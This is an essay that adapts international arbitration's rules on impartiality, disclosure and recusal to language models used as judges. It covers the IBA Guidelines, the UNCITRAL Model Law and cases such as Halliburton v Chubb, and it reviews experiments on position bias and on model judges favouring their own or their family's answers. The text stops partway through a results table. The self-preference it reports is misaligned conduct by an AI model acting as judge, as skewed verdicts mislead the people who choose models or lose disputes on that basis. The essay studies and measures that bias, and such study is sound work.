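# Applying the Impartiality and Disclosure Rules of International Arbitration to Language Models Acting as Judges

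## Model judges, arbitrators and the problem they share

A model judge is a language model used to score, rank or decide between submissions, either other models' answers or the two sides' cases in a real dispute. Its verdicts are worth little if it favours a submission for reasons other than quality. International arbitration, in which private individuals settle disputes between companies or states, has detailed rules for decision-makers who may be too close to one side, and these rules may be adaptable to models.

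A medical experiment shows the difficulty. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight language models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, answer 620 clinical questions that practising US physicians had submitted to the OpenEvidence platform. Each model then received all eight answers to a question at once, including its own, in random order and without names. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, then ranked all eight from best to worst, with no ties. Its instructions were to act as an expert US physician and not to try to identify which model had written each answer. All eight judges still ranked their own answers higher, on average, than the other seven judges ranked those same answers.

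A judge that ranks itself first may be right. Claude Opus 5 put its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the eight judges together also ranked Opus first, by a wide margin. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared how different judges rated the same answer, rather than just counting wins. They had not finished their blinded physician review, so they could compare one model's judgments only with those of the seven others, not with clinicians' judgments of which answers were better.

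### How a model judge works

To use a language model as a judge, the deployer (the person or body that chooses the judge, writes its instructions and uses its verdicts) gives it a prompt containing the question, one or more responses and usually a rubric, which is a list of the qualities to look for. The model returns a verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge scores a single response, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two responses. In reference-guided scoring, it also gets a reference answer to grade against, which helps on factual questions where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable.

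Many of these prompts use courtroom language. The one in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, identifies the responses only as coming from "Model A" and "Model B", and requires a letter and a confidence between 0 and 1, with no explanation. The prompt in *PReMISE* (2026) includes a numbered rubric and the instruction "Be objective. Do not let response position influence your decision."

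A prompt can ask a model judge to be impartial, but whether the model complies has to be tested. The effect of position is the easiest to check, because the deployer can swap the two responses and ask again. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) reports such a check on Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, which compared pairs of text continuations. It chose whichever text came first 58.1% of the time, and its verdicts in the two orders agreed in only 77.3% of matches. The prompt did not mention position, so the result doesn't show whether an instruction about it would work. Verdicts can also change when the input stays the same. In one of the tests in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a judge gave a different verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at the setting meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible.

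Deployers can handle order effects and noise fairly well. Shuffling the order of answers spreads the advantage of going first across all candidates (the models being judged), and repeating the question averages out some of the noise. Neither method corrects a judge's bias towards one particular candidate, because that error is in the same direction every time.

Model judges can grade open-ended work that has no reference answer, at a scale where human graders would be too slow or too expensive. *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026) describes developers using them to iterate quickly while building new models. According to *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), public leaderboards and internal evaluations now commonly use a single judge. Developers also use judges' verdicts in training. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) explains that pairwise choices are central to collecting the preference data used to align models, while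 scores are used for reward modelling (training a second model to predict which outputs deserve approval) as well as for grading and feedback for students. A judge's preferences can therefore be passed on to the next generation of models, where they are much harder to detect than on a leaderboard.

Medical research on model judges relies heavily on OpenAI. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found judges from the company's GPT family in 36 of 49 studies, and 27 of those used no other family as a judge. A recruiter who has a model rank job applications is using the same method. Researchers have also started to test it on disputes. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) tested how models would settle 259 contested markets on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The models could approximate the decisions of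 UMA, the system that settles these markets, though some were noticeably less reliable than others.

### What arbitration is

In arbitration, two parties who cannot resolve a dispute appoint a third person to resolve it for them instead of going to court. The Law Commission, the statutory body that reviews the law of England and Wales, describes arbitration in roughly these terms in its *Review of the Arbitration Act 1996* (2023). The third person is called an arbitrator, a panel of arbitrators is a tribunal, and their decision is an award. The disputes range from rent reviews and shipping contracts to investors' claims against states.

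The parties to an arbitration choose who decides their dispute. Under the Model Law, a template statute that UNCITRAL (2008), the United Nations' trade-law commission, offers to states, they can agree on how many arbitrators to have and how to appoint them. If they agree on neither, each side names one arbitrator and those two name a third. A court can step in if someone stalls for thirty days. The dispute in *Halliburton Company v Chubb Bermuda Insurance Ltd* (2020), which the UK Supreme Court decided, began much like this. After the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, the contractor Halliburton claimed on its liability policy with the insurer Chubb, which refused to pay. Each company selected an arbitrator, but they could not agree on a chairman, so the High Court appointed Mr Rokison, whom Chubb had proposed.

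Arbitration differs from private advice because courts enforce the result, including courts in other countries. The New York Convention of 1958 obliges its member states to recognise foreign awards as binding. It had 172 parties in April 2024, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's page *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards* (2024). A court may refuse enforcement only on a short list of grounds, which does not include a plain mistake about the facts or the law. UNCITRAL's *Accession Kit for States intending to become Parties to the Convention* lists five grounds that the losing side can raise, such as an invalid arbitration agreement or a denial of due process, and two that a court can raise by itself, including public policy.

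Challenging the award in the place where the tribunal made it is hardly easier. The losing party has three months to apply under the Model Law, the grounds are again limited to a fixed list, and the courts do not review the merits, as the law-firm site International Arbitration Attorney points out. The losing party usually cannot appeal, although some commodity traders agree in advance on a second tribunal to hear appeals, and English law has a form of appeal on points of law.

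The choice of arbitrator therefore matters a great deal. In Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean observe that a significant share of the effort and cost of a commercial arbitration goes into picking the tribunal, because different arbitrators can reach different results on the same law and facts. All three belong to Kleros, a platform that settles disputes with crowdsourced jurors, so they have some stake in how people see the alternatives. But their point about selection follows fairly directly from the finality of awards.

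### Impartiality, independence and how things look

Arbitration lawyers distinguish between impartiality and independence, which people use interchangeably in ordinary speech. Impartiality is a state of mind in which the arbitrator is neutral between the parties, while independence is the absence of ties to the parties or the dispute. An arbitrator can have one without the other. For example, an arbitrator who once worked for a party may still judge it fairly, and one who has no ties to a party may still be biased against it.

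Legal systems disagree about how much independence matters for its own sake. The Model Law allows a party to challenge an arbitrator over justifiable doubts about impartiality or independence, and the International Bar Association's (2024) *Guidelines on Conflicts of Interest in International Arbitration* require both from appointment until the proceedings end. English law requires only impartiality. The Law Commission recommended keeping it that way, arguing that an arbitrator's connections matter only if they affect impartiality or the appearance of it, and that complete independence may be unattainable because the few people who know a specialised trade have usually met everyone else in it. The second argument applies fairly strongly to language models, because the developers who can train a strong judge are often the ones whose models are being judged.

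A language model has no family or personal finances, but it does have ties in the lawyer's sense of connections to a party. Its developer sells competing products, the same people built sibling models, and its training history may include text written by one of the candidates. Whether these ties affect its verdicts is a separate question, as it is for people. The public tends to see AIs as free of the "baggage" of relationships and interests that people with power carry, according to *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), which cites the Albanian government's announcement that it had appointed an AI agent as minister for public procurement.

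Arbitration law also separates actual bias from the appearance of it, and the Halliburton case shows why. While the arbitration was under way, Mr Rokison accepted another appointment from Chubb, in a claim arising from the same disaster, without Halliburton's knowledge. When Halliburton found out, it asked the courts to remove him. The Supreme Court asked whether a fair-minded and informed observer would conclude that there was a real possibility of bias, so it did not have to establish whether he secretly favoured Chubb. It decided that, on the facts known by the time of the hearing, such an observer would not reach that conclusion.

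Actual bias can be measured more directly in a model judge than in a human arbitrator. Nobody could have had Mr Rokison decide the claim two hundred times with the companies' names swapped, but a deployer can do more or less that with a language model. The eight-answer experiment did something similar by having tied and untied judges rank identical text. Such tests need a decent standard of comparison, and other models are a doubtful one because they may share the same blind spots. The appearance of bias still matters, because most people subject to a verdict can't rerun the judge and must rely on what they can find out about its ties.

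### Evaluation and adjudication

Model judges work in two settings that differ a good deal in who gets hurt and who can complain.

In evaluation, the "parties" are the candidates and the developers behind them. A partial judge ranks a rival developer's model lower than it deserves and misleads whoever chooses a product based on that ranking. Ansari and colleagues warn that biased judges could favour unsafe medical models and so influence which ones clinics deploy. The healthcare review adds that, even without favouritism, a GPT judge will give high marks to errors that GPT models systematically miss, because it misses them too.

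Hardly anyone in this chain is in a position to object to the judge. The candidate is software, and its developer may learn about the judge only when the results come out. The developer can then protest in public, but a complaint from a company that has just lost will seem motivated by the loss. Patients will never have heard of the benchmark. Only the deployer, who chose the judge, could easily replace it.

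With no rule requiring or forbidding their choices of judge, researchers have improvised rough versions of several arbitral practices. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, used Claude as judge and evaluated no other Anthropic model, so that the judge would never score its own family. An arbitrator who declines a case for such a reason has recused himself. *Beyond Leaderboards* discloses among its limitations that the judge in one test shares a family with a compared model. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) deliberately builds in the tie by having every model rank an anonymous set of answers that includes its own.

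In adjudication, a wrong decision directly harms the person or firm that loses. Ast and colleagues gave two models the same 99 customer complaints against Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, with identical instructions. ChatGPT 5.5 found for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in fourteen. Ast and colleagues report no connection between Lemon and either developer, so this looks like a leaning toward one side without any tie to it, which rules about independence would never detect. A model judge could also have more familiar ties, for instance if its developer were a party to the dispute or if only one side had used the same model to write its submissions.

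A losing party in an arbitration has a recognised way to object, unlike a patient affected by a benchmark's results. To use it, the party needs to know which model and version decided the case. It may also have had no say in choosing the model. As Ast and colleagues note, a company that knows a certain version tends to rule in its favour has a strong incentive to name that version in its dispute clause. The customer probably agreed to the clause while opening an account.

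### Which ties matter

Some ties between a judge and a candidate seem to do no damage, which counts against the simple rule of banning them all. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a test of a policy assistant for students, GPT-5.4 was both judge and candidate and ranked itself first. Two judges that were not candidates, one from Google and one from Qwen, also ranked it first. Its lead over the runner-up was smaller than the sampling noise, so this is weak evidence in either direction. *AURA-Eval* (2026) tested the effect of ties more directly, with a panel of three judges that rated the safety of AI agents' behaviour. For each of four models that shared a developer with one of the judges, it replaced that judge with one from DeepSeek. The share of behaviour rated safe changed by at most two percentage points, with no statistically detectable effect. However, a panel of three dilutes the influence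 of any one judge, and a verdict of safe or unsafe leaves less room for taste than a ranking of eight essays.

The question therefore has to be divided into three that evidence can answer. The first is which of a model judge's ties predict biased verdicts. One can test this by giving the same submission to different judges and checking whether those with a given tie favour it more than those without. The second is whether the people affected can find out that the tie exists. A shared brand name is public, but often only the developer knows what text went into training. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which discusses outside bodies that would check AI systems, draws a similar distinction between evaluators' financial conflicts, which disclosure and recusal can manage, and their political and ideological conflicts, which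 are harder to identify. The third question is whether, if a tie predicts bias and someone knows of it, anyone with a reason to object can get the judge replaced or its verdict thrown out before other people rely on it.

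## What arbitration requires of an arbitrator: texts, rulings and an experiment

Arbitration lawyers have worked on versions of these three questions for decades, and many of their answers are in one short document, the IBA Guidelines. It consists of seven General Standards, each with an explanation, and four lists of typical situations. A working group of 19 experts prepared the first edition in 2004, and the IBA reconsiders the text every ten years. More than sixty people worked on the 2024 edition and sent their draft to hundreds of arbitration institutions for comment.

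The Guidelines are not binding law, and they give way to national law, institutional arbitration rules and any other binding instrument the parties choose. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *IBA Publishes Updated Guidelines On Conflicts Of Interest In Arbitration* (2024) describes them as "soft law" meant to make the handling of conflicts more uniform. National rules on conflicts often differ significantly, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *Given the green light the IBA modernises guidelines on conflicts of interest* (2024) points out, but parties and tribunals widely adopt the Guidelines. Judges also consult them. Slaughter and May's *Halliburton v Chubb*, a law-firm commentary on the Deepwater Horizon insurance case, reports that the UK Supreme Court thought they could help a court identify an unacceptable conflict and work out what an arbitrator may need to disclose.

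The Model Law binds arbitrators once a state has enacted it, and in 1985 the UN General Assembly recommended that all states consider doing so. Article 12 of the Model Law covers disclosure and the grounds for a challenge (a party's formal request to remove an arbitrator). The phrase "justifiable doubts" comes from this article, which doesn't define it. Much of the Guidelines is an attempt to work out what the phrase means in practice.

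### When an arbitrator has to step down

Under General Standard 2, arbitrators who have any doubt about their ability to be impartial or independent must decline the appointment, or resign if the case has started. Arbitrators who have no such doubt must still decline or resign if a reasonable third person who knew the relevant facts would have justifiable doubts about them, unless the parties have validly accepted the conflict. The IBA counts doubts as justifiable when that person would conclude that the arbitrator is likely to be "influenced by factors other than the merits of the case".

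This test is objective because it does not depend on what the arbitrator or the complaining party feels. The imaginary observer is also well informed. A connection that looks damning in a headline may look harmless to someone who knows that it ended years ago or involved a different part of a large company.

The full definition is vaguer than it first appears, because it refers to a "likelihood" that the arbitrator "may" be influenced, and a likelihood of a possibility is hard to quantify. Two sensible people could agree on every fact about an arbitrator and still disagree about whether the test is met.

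An arbitrator who discovers a disqualifying tie must withdraw at any stage of the case, even a week before the award, when replacing an arbitrator is far more expensive than before the first hearing. The explanation to the Guidelines acknowledges this practical problem but rejects any exception for it.

Article 12(2) of the UNCITRAL Model Law has the same objective test and adds two rules. A party can also challenge an arbitrator who lacks qualifications that the parties agreed on. A party that appointed an arbitrator, or took part in the appointment, can challenge that arbitrator only for reasons it discovered after the appointment. It can't choose someone whose ties it already knows about, wait to see how the case goes, and then object to those ties.

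### What an arbitrator has to disclose

Disclosure has a lower threshold than removal. Under General Standard 3, arbitrators must disclose facts that may, "in the eyes of the parties", give rise to doubts about their impartiality or independence. Suppose an arbitrator acted two years ago as counsel for a subsidiary of one of the parties, in an unrelated case, and has had no dealings with the company since. The opposing party might well worry about this, so the arbitrator must disclose it. A challenge could still easily fail, because removal depends on whether a reasonable third person would expect the earlier work to affect the award.

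The lower threshold for disclosure follows from the duty to step down. Arbitrators who believe that a tie disqualifies them should already have declined the case, so if they had to disclose only such ties, nobody who remained on a tribunal would have anything to disclose. The IBA explains that the purpose of disclosure is to let the parties judge whether they agree with the arbitrator's assessment and look into the matter further if they wish.

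An arbitrator who is unsure whether to disclose something should disclose it. A party that wants to delay the case can object to whatever is disclosed, but the Guidelines reduce that risk by providing that a disclosure is neither an admission of a conflict nor a presumption in favour of removal. The duty to disclose continues throughout the case. Some arbitrators ask the parties at the outset to accept any conflicts that may arise later, but a party that agrees is still entitled to hear about new facts as they come up.

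Sometimes an arbitrator should disclose a tie but a duty of secrecy forbids it, perhaps because the tie involves a confidential client. Under General Standard 3(e), the arbitrator should then decline the appointment or resign. A similar rule for model judges would put pressure on any developer that keeps its training data secret.

English law handles confidentiality a little more flexibly. In the Halliburton case, the UK Supreme Court held that the duty to disclose does not override the duty of confidentiality, so the arbitrator needs the consent of whoever is owed confidentiality. That consent can be implicit, for example where it is customary in a trade to accept such disclosures. Lady Arden, one of the five judges, suggested that an arbitrator who receives a second appointment involving the same company can usually tell the parties to the first case about it without breaching anyone's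 confidence, by naming only the company common to both cases.

Under General Standard 3(g), an arbitrator's failure to disclose something they should have does not necessarily mean that a conflict exists or that the arbitrator should be disqualified. The reasoning is that staying silent about a fact doesn't make someone partial, so what matters is the fact itself. This is logical, but it weakens the incentive to disclose, because an arbitrator caught hiding a fairly minor tie may suffer only damage to their reputation. English judges are somewhat less forgiving and treat the failure itself as a factor that a fair-minded observer would consider.

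The wording of the disclosure duty also varies from text to text. Article 12 of the UNCITRAL Model Law covers circumstances "likely to give rise to justifiable doubts", which ties disclosure closely to the test for removal. The UK Supreme Court's version covers matters that "might reasonably" give rise to such doubts. This is broader, since a matter might raise a doubt without being likely to, but the standard is still that of a reasonable outsider. Slaughter and May note that the IBA Guidelines take a different approach. Only the Guidelines start from the parties' own point of view, so only they clearly cover a worry that a particular party has and most observers would not share.

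### Who has to look for ties, and whose ties count

General Standard 7 requires arbitrators to make reasonable enquiries, because they could otherwise avoid the duty to disclose by not looking. Ignorance does not excuse an arbitrator who fails to enquire. The parties must investigate as well. Each must report, without waiting to be asked, any direct or indirect relationship between the arbitrator and itself, other companies in its group, whoever controls it, and anyone with a direct economic interest in the award, such as a firm funding the claim. It must also identify its lawyers and name anyone else the arbitrator should include in these enquiries.

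Placing the duty on both sides makes sense because each has information the other lacks. The arbitrator may never have heard of a hedge fund paying for the claim, and the party may not know that the arbitrator's law firm advises that fund.

Many ties belong to an arbitrator's firm rather than to the arbitrator personally. Under the IBA's General Standard 6(a), an arbitrator "in principle" bears the identity of their law firm or employer. But the IBA adds that a firm's work involving one of the parties doesn't necessarily create a conflict, or even a need for disclosure. Whether it does depends on the nature, timing and scope of the work, how the firm is organised, and the arbitrator's relationship with the firm. A partner in a two-office firm that depends on one client is in a different position from a partner in a firm with thousands of lawyers, one of whom once reviewed a lease for a party's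 subsidiary.

The same standard applies to the parties. A person or company may count as a party if it controls that party, has a direct economic interest in the award or would have to indemnify the party for it. A company that the party controls may also count as that party. Otherwise a business could avoid the rules by bringing its claim through a subsidiary, or by having a subsidiary pay the arbitrator. A model judge's closest equivalent of an employer is its developer, so how the rules apply to the model will depend largely on how far this comparison holds.

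Under General Standard 5(b), a tribunal's secretaries and assistants owe the same duty of independence and impartiality as the arbitrators, including the duty of disclosure, and the tribunal is responsible for their compliance. The provision was written with human assistants in mind and does not mention software. But its rationale is that someone who summarises the evidence or prepares a draft can influence the result without having a vote, and that applies to a language model doing the same work.

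### Accepting a known conflict

Parties may accept a conflict, for example because they value the arbitrator's expertise or think the tie is too old to matter. In most situations, General Standard 4 gives a party 30 days to object after it receives a disclosure or otherwise learns of the facts. If it doesn't object in that time, it loses the right to raise those facts later.

The 30 days can start before a party knows the facts it would object to. The IBA treats a party as having learned whatever a reasonable enquiry would have revealed, so a company that never looked up its arbitrator's published CV can't complain two years later about something printed there. The rule prevents parties from holding back an objection to use if they lose. It also assumes that a party can find the information with reasonable effort.

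Article 4 of the UNCITRAL Model Law covers objections more broadly. A party gives up its right to object if it actually knows that a rule has been breached and carries on without objecting promptly, provided that the parties were free to change that rule.

For the more serious conflicts, all the parties, the other arbitrators and any appointing institution must know about the conflict in full. All the parties must also expressly agree that the person may serve, and silence does not count as agreement. For the most serious conflicts, even express agreement is invalid.

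### The four lists

The Guidelines sort common situations into four conflict tiers according to what has to happen next.

The Non-Waivable Red List covers situations in which someone would more or less be judging their own case. An arbitrator may not be a party, be employed by one, or sit on a party's board. The parties can't accept such a person even if they want to.

The Waivable Red List contains serious conflicts that fully informed parties may expressly accept. Examples are an arbitrator who belongs to the same law firm as one side's counsel and one whose spouse or sibling has a significant economic interest in the outcome.

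An arbitrator must disclose anything on the Orange List, and the parties then have 30 days to object. The list includes two or more appointments by the same party within the past three years, more than three by the same law firm in that period, and a close friendship or enmity with a party's counsel. Two arbitrators who share an employer must also disclose it, which suggests that the IBA sees ties within a tribunal as a possible problem even when no arbitrator has a tie to a party.

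Arbitrators need not disclose anything on the Green List, such as a social media connection to one of the parties or having spoken at the same conference as a party's lawyer. Without a list like this, cautious arbitrators would disclose every acquaintance, and the parties would struggle to find the disclosures that mattered.

Many kinds of tie appear in several tiers, depending on how strong the tie is. The table below groups some of the IBA's entries by kind of tie.

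| Kind of tie | Non-Waivable Red | Waivable Red | Orange | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial interest | Significant interest in a party or the outcome | Shares in a privately held party | Material shareholding in a publicly listed party | Insignificant shareholding in a publicly listed party |
| Advising a party | Current or regular advice that brings the arbitrator or their firm significant income | Current or regular advice without significant income | Acted as the party's counsel within the past three years, with no continuing relationship | Contact before appointment only about availability, qualifications or possible chairpersons |
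| The firm's business with a party | No separate entry | Significant current commercial relationship | Current services that fall short of a significant relationship and do not involve the arbitrator or the dispute | Unrelated services by an allied firm that shares no significant fees with the arbitrator's firm |
| Views on the dispute | No separate entry | Gave a party legal advice or an expert opinion on it | Publicly advocated a position on the case | Published a general opinion on a legal issue that also arises in it |

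The IBA's lists depend heavily on adjectives. The parties can expressly consent to an arbitrator who regularly advises one of them, unless the income from that work is "significant". The IBA admits that the lines between the lists can be thin and that people can debate where a situation belongs, but it declines to define such words further because it considers more definition counterproductive. That may be right for a profession whose members share a rough sense of what counts as a big client, but people without that background would probably need numerical thresholds.

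The lists are also only illustrative. The General Standards prevail over them, and arbitrators have to consider situations that no list mentions. An arbitrator whom one party has appointed many times may need to disclose appointments that are four or five years old, even though they fall outside the three-year period.

A footnote to the entry on repeat appointments makes an allowance for specialised fields. In maritime, sports and commodities arbitration, the parties may have to choose from "a specialised pool of individuals" or a mandatory list, and they may know that repeat appointments are customary. Disclosure may still be desirable, but how much an arbitrator has to disclose, and what follows from the repeat appointments, may differ. Hill Dickinson's *IBA Guidelines 2024* cites the Halliburton litigation, in which the London Maritime Arbitrators Association explained that multiple appointments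 are relatively common under its procedures because several disputes often arise from the same incident.

The footnote makes a limited exception for fields with few qualified arbitrators. It covers only repeat appointments, where everyone in the field knows the custom and both sides can draw on the same small pool. It doesn't permit an arbitrator to hold shares in a shipping company on the grounds that few other people understand shipping.

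### How courts apply the tests

None of these lists existed in 1968, when the US Supreme Court decided *Commonwealth Coatings Corp. v Continental Casualty Co.* A painting subcontractor had gone to arbitration to recover money for a job. The third member of the panel, who was supposed to be neutral, was an engineering consultant whose regular customers had included the main contractor. It had paid him about $12,000 over four or five years, some of it for work on the projects in dispute. The subcontractor found out only after the award.

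The Court threw the award out by six votes to three, even though the panel had been unanimous and the subcontractor did not accuse the consultant of actual bias. The dissenters thought the award should have stood for those two reasons. Justice Black wrote that arbitrators must disclose any dealings that might create an impression of possible bias. Justice White joined that opinion but added a more cautious one, in which he wrote that arbitrators need not disclose their whole business history but must disclose a substantial interest in a firm that has done more than trivial business with a party. American courts have disagreed ever since about how far the ruling goes.

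In *Halliburton v Chubb* the arbitrator, Mr Rokison, also failed to disclose something he should have, but he was not removed. Chubb had later appointed him in a claim by the rig's owner, Transocean, and he had also accepted a joint nomination in a dispute between Transocean and a different insurer. The worry was that Chubb could give him evidence and arguments in its dispute with Transocean that Halliburton would never see or be able to answer.

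The UK Supreme Court held that disclosure is a legal duty in England, and not merely good practice, and that Mr Rokison had breached it by saying nothing about the appointment from Chubb. It then refused to remove him, for five reasons:

- It had not been clear at the time that the law required disclosure.
- The Transocean cases had begun several months after Halliburton's.
- He had replied to the complaint in a measured way, explaining that a preliminary issue would probably dispose of the later cases (as it did) and that he would otherwise consider resigning from them, so Chubb was unlikely to gain any advantage.
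- He had received no secret financial benefit.
- Nothing suggested unconscious ill will towards Halliburton.

The Court reached this result partly by assessing the facts at two dates. A court decides whether an arbitrator breached the duty of disclosure by how things looked when the duty arose, but decides whether there is a real possibility of bias by what is known by the time of the hearing to remove the arbitrator. Events between those dates can therefore save an arbitrator who breached the duty from removal, as they did here.

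The first of those reasons no longer applies, since every arbitrator in England now has notice of the duty. On similar facts today, failing to disclose would be harder to explain, and a fair-minded observer might draw a worse conclusion from it. Whether disclosure is required could still depend on the customs of the field. The Halliburton case involved a type of policy known as the Bermuda Form, and the Court held that overlapping appointments in that field had to be disclosed unless the parties had agreed otherwise. It might not have required disclosure in a field where parties accept such appointments as normal.

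The Arbitration Act 2025, which followed the Law Commission's review, has since put the duty into statute. It requires people to disclose circumstances that might reasonably give rise to justifiable doubts about their impartiality, both when someone approaches them about an appointment and throughout the case. In substance this is the Halliburton test. Slaughter and May report that the Supreme Court did not rule out a duty to make reasonable enquiries in some circumstances. The Act settles what the Court left open by extending the duty of disclosure to circumstances of which an arbitrator ought reasonably to be aware, so an arbitrator who fails to make enquiries may still breach it.

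A Canadian case, *Vento Motorcycles v Mexico*, dealt with what happens to an award when there are doubts about only one of the three arbitrators. Vento, an American motorcycle company, brought a claim against Mexico under the North American Free Trade Agreement, and the tribunal unanimously rejected it. Vento later learned that, during the case, the arbitrator appointed by Mexico had been in contact with Mexican officials about placing him on lists of potential panellists for other trade disputes.

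The Ontario judge who first heard Vento's application found a reasonable apprehension of bias, which is the Canadian version of the appearance test. The judge let the award stand because the other two arbitrators, whose impartiality nobody doubted, had reached the same conclusion. In 2025 the Ontario Court of Appeal set the award aside.

The Court of Appeal's approach is safer than the first judge's wherever panel members confer. Arbitrators discuss the case in private, and one of them may persuade the others or steer them away from an argument, so counting the two untainted votes assumes that the third member had no influence on them. The first judge's view still has some merit, because two arbitrators with no known ties were enough for a majority, and starting again would take years. The Court of Appeal's reasoning is weaker where panel members decide separately and someone adds up their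 votes, as usually happens with panels of model judges.

The rulings differ on how much weight a failure to disclose should carry, partly because the facts differed. The consultant in *Commonwealth Coatings* had taken money from one side for work on the disputed projects, while Mr Rokison had taken another appointment that was openly paid and soon over. Even under General Standard 3(g), which considers the undisclosed tie rather than the failure to disclose it, the consultant's position would have been much harder to defend than Mr Rokison's.

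### Do arbitrators favour the party that appointed them?

All these rules rest on experienced lawyers' judgments, made mostly without experiments, about which ties are likely to influence people. The lists omit one of the most common ties in arbitration, a single appointment by a party. This is a normal part of the system and is neither a conflict nor something that needs managing, though repeat appointments can be a problem under the Guidelines. General Standard 5(a) holds arbitrators to the same duties however they were appointed, and UK Supreme Court judges took the same view of English law in Halliburton.

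Commentators have long suspected that party-appointed arbitrators lean towards whoever appointed them. Past awards can't show whether this is true, because parties do not choose arbitrators at random. An investor will look for someone whose published views favour investors. If that person then decides for the investor, they might have decided the same way if the state had appointed them. In Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, Sergio Puig separates this selection effect from an affiliation effect, in which the appointment itself makes an arbitrator more sympathetic to the appointing party, possibly without the arbitrator noticing.

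The difference matters for choosing a remedy. Under one proposal, blind appointment, arbitrators do not find out which side selected them. That could prevent an affiliation effect, because arbitrators can't feel loyal to an appointer they can't identify. It would not address selection, since the investor could still pick the investor-friendly candidate.

Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, isolated the affiliation effect with survey experiments on arbitration professionals around the world. They randomly told some participants that a party had appointed them and others that their appointment was blind. Random assignment should have spread investor-friendly and state-friendly arbitrators evenly between the groups, so a systematic difference in their answers could be attributed to the appointment. The experiments found that professional arbitrators were predisposed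 to favour the party that had appointed them.

This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than any count of past awards. It also casts doubt on the assumption that arbitrators can disregard who appointed them by trying to be neutral, because the participants were working professionals who knew they were supposed to be impartial.

It is much weaker evidence about how often party appointment changes the result of a real case. Unlike survey participants, arbitrators in a real case have a fee at stake and may hope for another appointment from the same company, so the effect could be larger in practice. But they also have to defend their views to two colleagues and sign a reasoned award, which could make it smaller. The evidence is also limited by the choice of participants, whom the public replication data (2017) describe as investment arbitrators, who hear claims by foreign investors against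 states. Someone who decides shipping disputes for the same few companies every year might behave differently.

The experiment compares groups, so it can't identify which arbitrators have the bias. A party could not use it to remove a particular arbitrator, since a court would want evidence about that person and the experiment provides only an average. It is better evidence for changing how arbitrators are appointed. The experiment also doesn't test which ties on the IBA's lists sway arbitrators, or by how much, so the lists' tiers still rest on professional judgment. Anyone adapting them to model judges would need to check separately that the highest-ranked ties are the most harmful.

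## Experiments on whether model judges favour their own work

An arbitrator who is also one of the parties has the closest possible tie to a party, and the IBA doesn't let the parties accept it. A model judge that scores its own answers is in much the same position. No one has directly tested whether most of the ties on the IBA's lists bias verdicts, but researchers have run many such tests on this one, and the results conflict.

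The experiments conflict partly because self-preference is hard to measure. A judge shows self-preference when it favours its own outputs more than their quality warrants, so counting how often it picks its own answer also includes cases where that answer was better.

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a child-safety benchmark, tested how seven models respond to risky prompts, such as a request for help in winning a child's trust. Three model judges scored each response from 1 (harmless) to 5, and a weighted average of 1.7 or more counted as a failure. Claude Opus 4.6 had 70% of the weight, GPT-5.4 had 25% and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 5%, so a 2 from Opus was enough to fail a response whatever scores the other two judges gave. Another Claude model, Fable 5, came first with a failure rate of 2.3%, and GPT-5.4 came last with 58.0%.

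This could reflect family preference, in which a judge also favours other models from its own family. However, Krishna-Kumar and colleagues chose the weights to match human labels as closely as possible, and the panel agreed with parents about as well as parents agreed with each other. GPT-5.4 was also on the panel and still came last. Claude models may well be safer with children, but agreement with parents can't settle the matter, because a panel could match parents on most responses and still be slightly lenient towards one family.

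### Separating quality from favouritism

Keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge avoids this problem. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Judges Matters* with four families of models that anyone can download: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, on 194 prompts, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own output, so the experiment measures family preference, not self-preference.

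In each comparison the judge had one unit of support to give, which went to the winner or was split equally in a tie. If the judge picked different winners in the two orders, each answer got half. The average support that judge family $j$ gave candidate family $c$ is then

$$P(j,c) = \mu + a_j + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average score, $a_j$ is how high the judge scores candidates in general, and $b_c$ is how well the candidate scores across all judges. $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra score this judge gives this candidate. Because the judge has only one unit to give in each comparison, it can't score every candidate high, so $a_j$ is zero and $\mu$ is 0.5. Family preference is $\gamma_{ff}$, the extra score when judge and candidate both come from family $f$.

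The obvious way to look for it is to read along a judge's row, comparing the support it gives its own family with the average it gives the other three. The trouble is that this difference equals $\frac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$. A strong family has a large $b_f$, so its judge will look biased even if it is perfectly fair. Awuni and colleagues instead read down the candidate's column, comparing the support a family gets from its own judge with the average it gets from the other three judges. Both sides of that comparison contain the same $b_f$, which cancels and leaves $\frac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$. (The factor of 4/3 appears because the $b$ terms sum to zero across the four families, as do the $\gamma$ terms in any row or column. The other three therefore average minus one third of the family's own value.)

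The results for Qwen and Yi show how much the choice matters. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers average support of 0.620. Because its four averages must add up to 2, the other three families averaged 0.460, so reading along the row gives Qwen a lead of 0.160. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497 and the others an average of 0.501, a lead of −0.004. By this measure, Qwen is badly biased and Yi is not biased at all.

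But the other judges also liked Qwen's answers and disliked Yi's, as the columns show:

| Candidate family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
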